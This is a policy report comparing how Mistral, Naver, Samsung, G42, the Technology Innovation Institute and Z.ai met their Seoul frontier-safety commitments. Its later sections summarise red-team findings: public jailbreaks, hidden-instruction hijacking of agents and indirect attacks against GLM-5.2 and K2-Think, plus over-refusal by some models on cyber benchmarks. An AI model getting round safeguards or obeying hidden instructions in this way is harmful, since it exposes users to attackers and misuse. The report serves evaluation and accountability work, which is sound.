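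The institute recorded biological, chemical and cyber evaluations as "Not Mentioned" for Mistral Large 3, the company's flagship at the time. It found no published specification of how Mistral wants its models to behave, and no information on whether the company would notify governments of serious incidents or share information about threats with other developers. These findings contributed to a failing grade.

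In April 2026 the institute sent all nine developers a survey about outside testing before release, risks from models used inside the company, and safety teams. Five answered, including Zhipu, and Mistral did not. Mistral also did not take part in the G7's Hiroshima reporting, but it did sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

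Mistral has released at least one safety tool for others to use. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral dévoile un modèle ouvert pour contrôler les contenus générés par l'IA* describes Shieldstral, an open model that checks content against rules developers write in ordinary language. It may help a business keep harmful text out of its product, but it does not affect how Mistral decides whether one of its own models is too dangerous to release.

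### Outside tests of Mistral's models

The institute's graders had results from four sets of safety tests built by outside researchers, including two from Stanford University. One Stanford set measures robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behavior, and the other checks models against risk categories drawn from government rules and company policies. A third set, from the Center for AI Safety, includes tests of honesty under pressure and of whether a model refuses when it should. The graders concluded that Mistral and DeepSeek did significantly worse than the other seven companies, and the institute advised Mistral to improve its weak results.

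Low scores on tests like these are evidence that a model has weaker protections against misuse. They don't show how much damage the misuse could do, because a model may readily answer a harmful request but lack the capability to help much. Some of the reviewers also considered good results on such benchmarks little more than "basic functionality".

There is better evidence on that second question for cyberattacks. When Mistral previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026, it reported that the model ranked in the top five on the Cyber Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The index measures how well models find and fix security flaws in real software. In one of its tests, a model must reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82%, higher than any other model.

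That score partly measures a model's willingness to do the test. Mistral notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on it because they refused. Large 4's 82% therefore shows that it is capable of hacking, but not that it is more capable than those models.

Large 4 also solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Anthropic used 35 of these exercises to test how dangerous Claude Opus 4.7 might be. The model solved 96%, and Anthropic said the latest frontier models had nearly exhausted tests of this type. Mistral instead presented its result as a reason to choose Large 4. A safety framework would specify in advance what score, or what other evidence of ability, would call for more safeguards.

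Before Mistral released the weights of Large 4, outside red-teamers tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This was sensible, because testers who meet fewer refusals can see more of what the model can do, and people who download the weights can often remove refusals with further training.

The timetable is harder to defend. While red-teaming was still under way, Mistral announced that it would release the weights by the end of the month, and it did not say that the release depended on the results. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported the release on 29 October, 23 days after the preview. Mistral may well have been prepared to delay if the testers had found something alarming, but without a published framework, outsiders can't tell what finding would have been alarming enough. This matters more for open weights than for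 a model behind an online service, because a company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Mistral's case for its position

Mistral argues for releasing capable cyber models openly. Security teams often have to prove that a flaw is real, which means doing some of the same work as an attacker. A closed model may refuse to help, and its provider might cut off access during an incident. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly get around closed models' safeguards, so refusals can hinder defenders more than criminals.

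This is a serious argument, and giving security companies and authorities early access to Large 4 is consistent with it. But getting around a closed model's safeguards takes effort, and the provider can detect the attempt and close the account, while an attacker who has downloaded the weights faces neither obstacle. Whether open release helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws the model finds, a question Mistral could have addressed in a framework.

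Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, disputes the case for worrying about extreme risks at all. The Future of Life Institute collected several of his statements. In February 2026 he told *Le Monde* that warnings about extreme risks were often "distraction tactics", and that the biggest risk in the near future was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He believes that some large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. In an earlier interview he described the discussion of existential risk, including the claim that language models can help make biological weapons, as ill defined and short on scientific evidence.

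Mensch was still making the political argument in September 2026, when he told CNBC that the US debate over AI safety had been a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

Some evidence supports Mensch's suspicion of the leading laboratories. One of the institute's reviewers complained of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The leading companies have also retreated from their promises to pause. And Mensch is right that expensive safety requirements could favor richer companies.

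Still, neither cost nor skepticism explains why Mistral has no framework. Cohere also competes with much larger companies, and it published one. It doubts the evidence on biological weapons for much the same reasons as Mensch, and it wrote those doubts into its framework. Mistral could have done the same. It could even have organized a framework around the danger Mensch takes most seriously, by describing what level of ability to manipulate voters would be intolerable in a model and what the company would do if a model reached it.

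In November 2026 Mistral also signed a declaration promoted by President Emmanuel Macron, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration was too weak. The declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), credits the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation. It also commits developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, "building on existing frameworks". Mistral had not published a framework of its own when the institute last checked in June.

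### What Mistral may be doing in private

The missing framework doesn't establish that Mistral fails to test its models or has no internal rules for releasing them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its work depends on what companies choose to disclose, so an outsider often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice. Its "Not Mentioned" entry for Large 3 describes only the public record. Mistral may have run biological tests without publishing the results, or it may never have run any. Its testing of Large 4 with state authorities shows that at least some of its safety work involves people outside the company.

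Regulators may also have documents that the public does not. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains that companies under the Code's safety rules give their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. If those rules cover Mistral's models, the company may have filed a framework without publishing it.

Such a filing would be good news about Mistral's practices, but it would not meet the Seoul promise, which called for publication. It also would not excuse the original delay, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, almost six months after the Paris summit, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to request information, access models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Mistral released the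 weights of Large 4 in the third month after that date, so the AI Office may be the first outside body able to require the company to explain how it decided the model was safe to release.

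## Naver and Samsung

Naver, the South Korean internet company that makes the HyperCLOVA X language models, met the Seoul deadline almost eight months early by announcing its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024. Its founder, Lee Hae-jin, had said at the summit that Naver would release safety guidelines that June, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*.

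Samsung Electronics also had a document ready for the Paris summit in February 2025, but it covers AI on phones and other devices and sets no limits for severe risks. The main uncertainties are whether Naver used its framework and whether Samsung had a model that needed one.

### The two risks in Naver's framework

In the English text of its framework, Naver (2024) describes two kinds of risk. Loss of control means AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". Misuse means using AI to develop biochemical weapons or for other purposes it was not built for.

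The Korean original is more guarded about loss of control. Naver (2024) writes there that this risk does not increase steadily as systems improve, but that some people think it could arise in very advanced ones, so Naver will keep checking for it. In the Korean definition, misuse doesn't depend on how advanced a system is. This helps explain why Naver has no capability thresholds and instead starts from what people will use a system for.

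### How often Naver promised to test

To watch for loss of control, Naver sorts AI systems into three levels:

- Hyperscale AI, which Naver does not define further, has no evaluation schedule.
- Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years. Naver evaluates these every three months, and again if their capability grows sixfold.
- Future AI does not exist yet. Naver will set a schedule once it knows what such systems can do.

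The sixfold rule would rarely bring an evaluation forward during steady progress, because capability would have to grow sixfold in less than three months, a pace that would multiply it by almost 1,300 in a year. The rule is more useful for a sudden jump, such as a switch to a much larger model.

Naver suggests estimating capability from the computing power used to train a system, which is convenient but can miss improvements. Naver's own paper *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) reports competitive results on Korean tests with much less training compute than similar-sized models had needed, and credits careful data selection and an efficient design. A system improved this way might not trigger the sixfold rule, though the next quarterly evaluation should still catch the change.

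The bigger gap is that Naver does not specify which tests it will run for loss of control, what results would be alarming, or what it would do about them. It could keep to its evaluation schedule and still have no rule for acting on a bad result.

### What Naver does about misuse

Naver does have rules for misuse. It decides what to do with a system based on whether the system is for general or special purposes and how much it needs safeguards.

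| Purpose | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Release it and monitor it afterwards | Withhold it until further safeguards reduce the risk |
| Special | Release it only to authorized users | Do not release it |

The English version gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of a special use, which would literally mean that Naver might offer a weapons model to authorized users. The Korean version has "development of biochemical substances" instead. This makes more sense, because Naver could offer a chemistry model to qualified researchers while blocking the same abilities in a general chatbot. Naver considers a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards a theoretical possibility.

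Staff from several departments discuss risks in a body called the Future AI Center. A working group decides which risks to take to the board, whose risk management committee makes the final decision.

Naver's rule against release is clearer than anything in Cohere's framework, but it depends on a model's need for safeguards. Naver does not explain how its staff should measure that need, so two teams could classify the same model differently. The framework also lacks security measures for model weights. By METR's count in December 2025, it was the only one of the twelve published frameworks without any. These gaps are consistent with SaferAI's score of 10% for the framework.

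### HyperCLOVA X and the three-month rule

Naver's framework calls for evaluating HyperCLOVA X every three months only if the model counts as frontier AI. In a blog post two months after announcing the framework, Naver (2024) called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" and, in the same sentence, the world's third "hyper-scale" generative model, a label that does not require any evaluation under the framework.

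If the first label was right, eight quarterly evaluations were due between the announcement in June 2024 and the next version of the framework in July 2026. Naver reported no results from them in the new version. It may have run them privately, since it did not promise in the 2024 framework to publish results.

By 2026 Naver could reasonably have argued that its models were behind the frontier. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B as strong frontier models and uses them as a realistic upper bound for tasks in which a model acts as an agent. Naver's model scored below GPT-5.1 in five of six comparisons on simulated customer service, but beat it on the sixth, telecom support, by 92.3% to 81.2%. Customer service scores, however, are weak evidence of dangerous capabilities.

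There is better evidence that Naver tests its models for ordinary harms. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), published two months before the framework, describes the process. A tester picks a topic, such as social bias or illegal activities, and a method of attack, such as role-playing or a false premise. The tester then attacks several versions of the model at once and scores their answers. The conversation continues from the most harmful answer, for up to seven turns. Naver used the results to collect data for making the model safer.

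This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, because it looks for a model's worst answer instead of stopping at the first refusal. Naver's August blog post mentions regular tests in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence and copyright infringement. Participants in a public red-teaming event in April 2024 also tried to get models to help with cyberattacks. But Naver's examples mostly concern offensive, false or illegal content, and none is a test for loss of control or help with biological weapons.

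The introductions to the later technical reports, *HyperCLOVA X THINK* and *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, cite Naver's 2021 AI ethics guidelines but don't mention the newer AI Safety Framework. According to the first, Naver filtered the training data, red-teamed the model and trained it to refuse some requests, all under those guidelines.

Naver released the 32B model's weights under a license that allows commercial use on certain conditions. Naver can't monitor downloaded copies or restrict them to authorized users, so under the 2024 rules the release was appropriate only if Naver had judged that the model needed few safeguards or already had enough.

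### The 2026 version

Naver published its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* on 7 July 2026. It refers to the 2024 framework as a "Beta" and shifts the focus from models to the services Naver builds with them. Naver now often combines several models, including some from other companies, in one service, and the same model can carry different risks in a shopping assistant than in a search engine.

The new version covers threats to life and physical safety, economic loss, and unjust discrimination. For each, Naver considers its users, the wider public and the businesses around its services. It classes services as riskiest if they have a high impact in areas that South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats as high-impact. Naver will assess their impact before launch and keep evaluating them afterwards.

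Naver's new version no longer includes loss of control as a category. It also omits the three-month schedule, the sixfold rule and the instruction not to release the riskiest systems. Naver will check whether a service meets its safety standards, but the new version does not specify what happens if the service fails.

Naver doesn't make clear whether version 2.0 replaces the 2024 framework or adds to it. Its PDF of the 2024 framework lists the AI Safety Center as the manager, and Naver set up that center in March 2026, so it seems to have reissued the PDF since then. This suggests that the company still maintains the older text, though the center may only be keeping an archive.

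If version 2.0 replaces the earlier framework, Naver has dropped the parts that came closest to the Seoul commitments. Naver has published the change and its reasons, as the commitments require. Its reasons for adding checks on services are good, but they don't justify ending the checks for loss of control, especially when Naver is introducing AI agents that act on a user's behalf.

The new version does carry out one earlier plan. In 2024 Naver said it would build the framework into its internal consultation process on AI ethics, and the 2026 edition of that process also covers safety. Naver applied the process to a service called AI Tab at every stage from design to launch, according to *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee So-hyun, 2026). This is the most specific example of Naver using its safety procedures on a product, but the company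 did not disclose what the review found or whether it changed anything. Naver also mentions an *AI Safety Progress Report*, which might contain such results, but copies are hard to find.

### Samsung's on-device framework

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. Samsung checks the quality and privacy of the data it collects, and documents its data and models. It then tests each model with public benchmarks for problems such as toxicity, bias and untruthful answers, and compares the scores with those of other models.

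A red team also attacks the model in an isolated test environment, by hand and with automated tools. If the testers find a weakness, the developers consider fixes such as retraining the model or choosing a safer one, and the testers plan a second assessment, which lets Samsung confirm that a fix worked.

The document contains no threshold for severe risk and no rule for withholding a model or halting its development. It does not mention biological weapons. Its security tests mainly cover defending Samsung's models against attackers, not whether someone could use a model to attack others.

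Samsung's document has no rules for severe risks, which is probably why METR lists it separately from the twelve published frameworks. The document includes red-teaming, but that would not be enough to qualify, because qualifying depends on which dangers the red team looks for and what the company does if it finds them.

Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, describes somewhat wider checks. Samsung says it evaluates generative AI for risks including "dangerous information", privacy leaks and harmful content. A governance council oversees development and takes important issues to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Neither document names Gauss, Samsung's family of generative models, or gives test results for any model.

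### The other pledge from Seoul

According to Samsung's ethics page, the company joined the Seoul AI Business Pledge in May 2024 and fulfilled it in Paris, partly by announcing its framework. The page does not mention the separate Seoul commitments, although Tech Monitor reported Samsung's participation in them at the time.

The Seoul AI Business Pledge is easy to confuse with the Seoul commitments. Companies announced the pledge on 22 May 2024, one day after the commitments, at a side event of the same summit. Eight companies signed both: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and Samsung. Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce and SK Telecom signed only the pledge, and Cisco joined them that August. The pledge's full text is in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024).

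| | Seoul commitments | Seoul AI Business Pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First signatories | 16 | 14 |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | Safety, innovation and inclusion in AI generally |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Yes | No |
| Halt if safeguards are inadequate | Yes, in extreme cases | No |
| Internal risk management | Yes | Yes |
| Support for startups and vulnerable groups | No | Yes |

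The Business Pledge includes some safety commitments. The signatories promised to identify risks, use the results of their own evaluations, and monitor and respond to incidents. They also agreed to consider outside evaluations "where appropriate", for example by a government AI safety institute. Samsung's framework fits these promises well.

The signatories of the Business Pledge also "recognize" the Seoul commitments and promise to work in line with them. That promise is too vague to bind a company such as Kakao or LG AI Research to publish thresholds. But keeping the Business Pledge does not release Samsung from the more specific promise it made the day before. The choice of Paris for announcing the framework matches the deadline in the Seoul commitments, whereas the Business Pledge has no deadline.

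### Whether Samsung has a frontier model

Samsung's best defence is that it may have had no frontier model to assess. The Seoul definition of frontier AI requires a model to match the most advanced models, which run on many processors in data centers. A model that runs on a phone is very unlikely to match them, because it has to fit in the phone's memory and work without draining its battery.

On this view, Samsung had no model to test against a severe-risk threshold or to halt. Its signature would still commit it to assess any frontier model it built later. The defence would not cover a larger Samsung model running on servers if it were advanced enough, and the on-device framework has no procedure for such a model.

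Samsung also promised to publish a safety framework by a set date. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is an illustrative draft for developers that have not reached the frontier. Samsung could have explained in a page or two why its models fall below the frontier, how it would notice if one reached it, and what it would do then.

Samsung's document therefore falls short of the central Seoul promise, but this probably creates little danger while the company's models stay small. Mistral's lack of a framework is more serious because Mistral releases the weights of much more capable models.

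### Scrutiny in South Korea

Korean press reports on the two companies mostly repeat what officials and executives have announced. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* covered the Business Pledge and quoted Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, on the need to minimize misuse of AI. It described the pledge as aligned with the Seoul commitments but did not examine how their requirements differ. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* likewise listed promises on watermarks and cooperation with safety institutes.

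Coverage of Naver's own work is similar. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver HyperCLOVA X Scores Higher in Safety Evaluation Than Other LLMs* (April 2024) gave examples of the model refusing violent and hateful requests and quoted a Naver official on the benefits of red-teaming. Lee So-hyun, reporting on the new framework in 2026, explained the move from models to services but did not mention that the framework no longer included loss of control. Lee quoted only Naver's head of AI safety policy.

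South Korea's AI Safety Institute would be better able than a newspaper to check Naver's work. Naver names the institute as a partner in version 2.0 and says it seeks advice from independent experts on safety evaluations and important decisions. Naver does not name the experts or report that the institute has evaluated any HyperCLOVA X model.

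## G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute

Two organizations from the United Arab Emirates, both based in Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul commitments. G42, a technology group, published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-owned research organization that makes the openly released Falcon language models, had not published a framework a year later.

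SaferAI ranked G42's written framework third of twelve, above those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google DeepMind. However, there is limited public evidence that G42 uses it.

### Two thresholds and four levels

G42 set two capability thresholds. A model crosses the biological one if it could enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage.

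*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reproduces G42's testing rules in its appendix. G42 starts with public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking. If the results can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 tests the model in more depth, using fine-tuning and software tools to draw out its full abilities. It may run these tests in Arabic or Hindi if it built the model for those languages. G42 also mentions a more ambitious option, an uplift study with safe laboratory work.

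G42 doesn't specify what benchmark score would trigger the deeper tests. It presumes that its own model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than another company's model that outsiders have evaluated and found definitively below that threshold. This saves a developer behind the frontier a lot of expensive testing. The presumption is less convincing for a specialized biology model, which could do badly on general questions and still be good at designing proteins.

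A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which G42 divides into four levels.

| Level | Against misuse of a released model | Against theft of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic measures such as a model card and a channel for reporting incidents | None; G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Real-time filters, later review of stored conversations, release to trusted users first | Role-based permissions, access only from approved locations, separate networks, red-teaming |
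| 3 | Anomaly detection, encrypted data handling, adversarial testing with specialists | Approval by several people for sensitive operations, encrypted weights, regular key changes |
| 4 | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Only level 2 has a threshold. A model that crosses either the biological or the cyber threshold requires level 2 in both columns, and G42 would then write a more advanced threshold that requires, for example, level 3. The levels above 2 therefore outline future policy more than they set rules G42 could apply today.

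Level 2 is still demanding. Even a "determined actor" should not be able to reliably get weapons advice from the model, and criminals or terrorists should be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. G42 must restrict the model's release if it can't meet the misuse standard, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't meet the security standard. This is close to what signatories agreed to in Seoul, although failing the misuse standard alone would not stop development.

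### SaferAI's part in the score

G42 ranks third because of its score on governance, one of the four dimensions that SaferAI averages. On the other three, G42 averages about 20%, behind Google DeepMind and Meta, which both average about 23%.

G42 scored 90% on each of four provisions. It created a Frontier AI Governance Board, whose four members include its top lawyer and the executive in charge of technology risk. It promised to give staff a way to report non-compliance anonymously, to share threat information with other companies and, in more detail, with the UAE government, and to have outsiders audit its compliance every year. It scored 0% for both oversight by a committee of its board of directors and naming an executive responsible for each risk.

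SaferAI and METR both advised G42 on which dangers to cover, and part of the effect on G42's SaferAI score can be measured. One criterion is whether third parties have validated a company's account of how its models could cause harm. SaferAI gave G42 50% on this criterion because G42 had consulted METR and SaferAI itself. Under SaferAI's weights, this adds about one percentage point to G42's total of 24%.

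SaferAI's mark of 90% for G42's external audits also looks generous. It gave the internal audits only 25% because they would check compliance with the policy but not necessarily whether the safeguards work, and G42 described its external audits as compliance checks too. Reducing the external audit mark to 25% would lower G42's score by another 1.6 points.

With both changes G42 would score just under 22%, about level with Meta and still above Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, so these two marks don't explain why it scored higher than those larger companies. G42 also had SaferAI's advice while it wrote the document, an advantage that a recount can't remove. G42's framework is one of six that contain all nine elements in METR's comparison, but METR also helped with the framework, so its checklist doesn't settle the matter either.

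### Eight months into the rollout

G42 planned to introduce the framework in three phases. It would set up governance bodies and basic security in the first six months, then expand red-teaming and monitoring in the next six, and keep improving after that. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) came out in October, when the first phase should have been over.

G42 had put some of the system in place by then. It reported that 92% of its full-time employees had completed basic training on AI risks and ethics. An outside company ran its anonymous hotline. G42 had also started a repository to track each model, including its risk assessments and tests, from the design phase onwards.

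Other parts of the system were unfinished. The executive council at the top had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had done little. G42 was still setting up procedures for reporting AI incidents and adding safety information to its model cards. It said external audits would take place but did not name an auditor or give a date. If the audits are annual, the first was due by February 2026.

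G42's October report included no dangerous-capability evaluation results, audit findings or accounts of incidents. G42 had mostly not promised to publish these. Its framework requires a report on tests of its most advanced models at least every six months, but only the governance board and senior executives receive it. The first was due by August 2025, and G42 did not mention having written it.

The Emirati newspaper Aletihad reported in *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) that G42's transparency report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". In October, G42 explained how it carries out risk assessments but did not publish one for any model. It mentioned Jais, its Arabic language model, only in a case study about a program that trains people to prepare data.

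G42 also launched an X-Risks Leaderboard alongside the framework, to measure the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard covers the subjects of both thresholds, so it could have been good evidence that G42 was using the framework. But in the October report, G42 presented two other leaderboards, one for medical models and one for Arabic text, and left out X-Risks.

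G42 has not always described its framework accurately. Its February announcement and October report both listed autonomous decision-making among the risks that have thresholds, but the framework includes it only as a risk G42 may add later.

G42's October report is also unclear about who can approve a release. In one part, G42 requires two review committees to sign off before launch, while in another it assigns sign-off to its responsible AI team. Business leaders can also ask for exemptions from the wider responsible AI policy, and G42 did not disclose how many it had granted.

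None of this shows that G42 has broken its own rules. Its models may never have come near either threshold, in which case the framework would have required little more than benchmark tests. But G42 could then show its compliance with one table in a model card, listing the model's scores next to those of an outside model that evaluators had found to be below the threshold. The table would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

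### Safety tests of the K2 models

More detailed test results are available for the K2 models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The university is a partner of G42, and the two set up a research foundation on responsible AI with Microsoft.

*K2-Think* (2025) reports the developers' own safety tests of K2-Think, a reasoning model. The model averaged 0.75 out of 1 across four kinds of test. It was good at refusing openly harmful requests but had "an apparent weakness to indirect attacks", and the developers acknowledged that their publicly deployed system needed thorough improvement.

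*K2-V2* (2025) tested a later model on 72 datasets and 14,700 examples. The model did better than K2-Think in every category the developers compared. They also looked for specific failures, including refusals of harmless requests, stereotyping, and final answers that don't match the model's reasoning.

This is more candid than anything in G42's transparency report. But the tests mainly measure whether a model refuses and how easily someone can trick it, while G42's thresholds depend on how much a model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A model with K2-Think's weakness to indirect attacks would probably fail G42's level 2 standard, but that standard applies only to models above a threshold. The results also can't show that G42 follows its framework, because it is unclear whether the framework covers models a partner develops.

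### The Technology Innovation Institute

SaferAI still counted the Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories without a framework when it revised its study in March 2026, thirteen months after the Paris deadline. Neither SaferAI nor METR mentions an explanation from the institute.

Open release doesn't justify going without a framework. Anyone can download a Falcon model and test it, which provides some transparency, but outsiders can't learn from those tests what result would have led the institute to keep the weights private. A rule for withholding weights matters most for open models, because a developer can't monitor or recall them after release.

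G42's framework contains a version of that rule. G42 may release a model openly at security level 1, but a model that crosses either threshold moves to level 2, and G42 must then restrict access to its weights. The institute could adopt the same approach in one paragraph and list the tests it would run first. Meta has also released the weights of many of its models, and it published a framework.

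The Seoul text makes no exception for state-owned signatories, so the institute isn't exempt either. State ownership may make publication more important. Signatories can keep sensitive details from the public and share them with their home governments, which works as a check if the government is independent of the developer. The institute's home government owns it, so the government would be reviewing its own organization's work.

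If the Falcon models are well behind the frontier, the lack of a framework may create little immediate danger. But the institute, like Samsung, would still be bound by its promise to publish one.

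## Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

Zhipu, a Beijing developer that now calls itself Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed them in February 2025. In December 2025, METR found no published safety framework from any of the three, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none from Z.ai.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Z.ai would therefore struggle to argue that its models are too weak for a missing framework to do much harm, an argument that Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute could make.

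### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, it gave access only to selected security partners and worked on its safeguards, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

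Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The table gives Z.ai's own results on three tests. CyberGym measures the ability to find known flaws, while the other two measure the ability to turn flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
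| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 within six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai can't have been entirely surprised. Axios reported that it had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. In June, its co-founder Jie Tang had also predicted that China would match Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Z.ai therefore had good reason to decide in advance how it would handle such abilities.

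GLM-5.3 may already have come close to Mythos on one test, ExploitBench. Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, while CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2% with some of its safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. Z.ai's figure is probably not greatly inflated, because CAISI's score for the earlier GLM-5.2, 21.4%, was three points below Z.ai's own. However, CAISI and Z.ai ran the test somewhat differently, and one benchmark can't establish that the models are equally dangerous.

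Z.ai released the weights in late August. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the release to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline. The delay gave software maintainers a little time to fix flaws, but Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify or use the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their models that are most capable at hacking.

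Z.ai noticed a dangerous ability, limited access and worked with outsiders before releasing the weights, as a framework would require. But it announced the length of the delay at the start, much as Mistral did with Large 4, and its model card doesn't specify what finding would have justified a longer delay. The card also has no results for the new safeguards.

Waiting longer would have hurt Z.ai commercially. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese labs keep up partly because they continue to improve their benchmark scores during the months American labs spend on pre-release testing. Without a published rule, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai will accept even a two-week delay again. Z.ai has since launched GLM-5.4 and made it available through a coding subscription, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

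### Z.ai's other disclosures

Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, in which 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing. The institute credited Z.ai with some useful incident-response procedures, some protection against threats from models used inside the company, and more transparency than its Chinese peers. It found no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers.

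In the previous edition, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assesses risks. But the reviewers thought that the companies disclosing such assessments, including Z.ai, paid too little attention to key categories of risk.

Z.ai's chief executive also signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Mistral's Arthur Mensch, by contrast, dismisses such concerns. The Z.ai chief executive's signature makes it harder to explain the company's missing framework as a disagreement about whether extreme risks deserve attention.

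The company also has the means to write a framework. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at $7 billion, and by July investors valued it at about $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Naver and Cohere managed to write frameworks, and a first version does not have to be long.

### Tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards

When CAISI published its assessment in July 2026, Z.ai had not reported its own results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. CAISI tested all three by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers, so its results describe the downloadable model. Z.ai's online service may have extra filters.

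CAISI first tested GLM-5.2 on 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each clearly stating a malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, and used the most effective one. The model still refused most requests, and its answers often became less detailed.

By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks from ExploitBench. In each task, the model had up to 300 turns to build an attack on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It probably didn't refuse because the tasks had no openly malicious purpose, but an attacker can also leave the purpose out of a request.

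GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. CAISI measured whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the test shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weak but not how much the model could help someone make a weapon.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, and none succeeded. Automated attacks designed for the model eventually worked, though it withstood more attempts than other open models. This resistance helps protect users from attackers but does little to stop users from misusing the model themselves.

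GLM-5.2 did worse in SaferAI's tests, where it refused no tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology (research that could serve both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's finding is closer to CAISI's results on its ten practical tasks than to those on its 30 openly malicious requests, so the wording and format of a test matter a lot.

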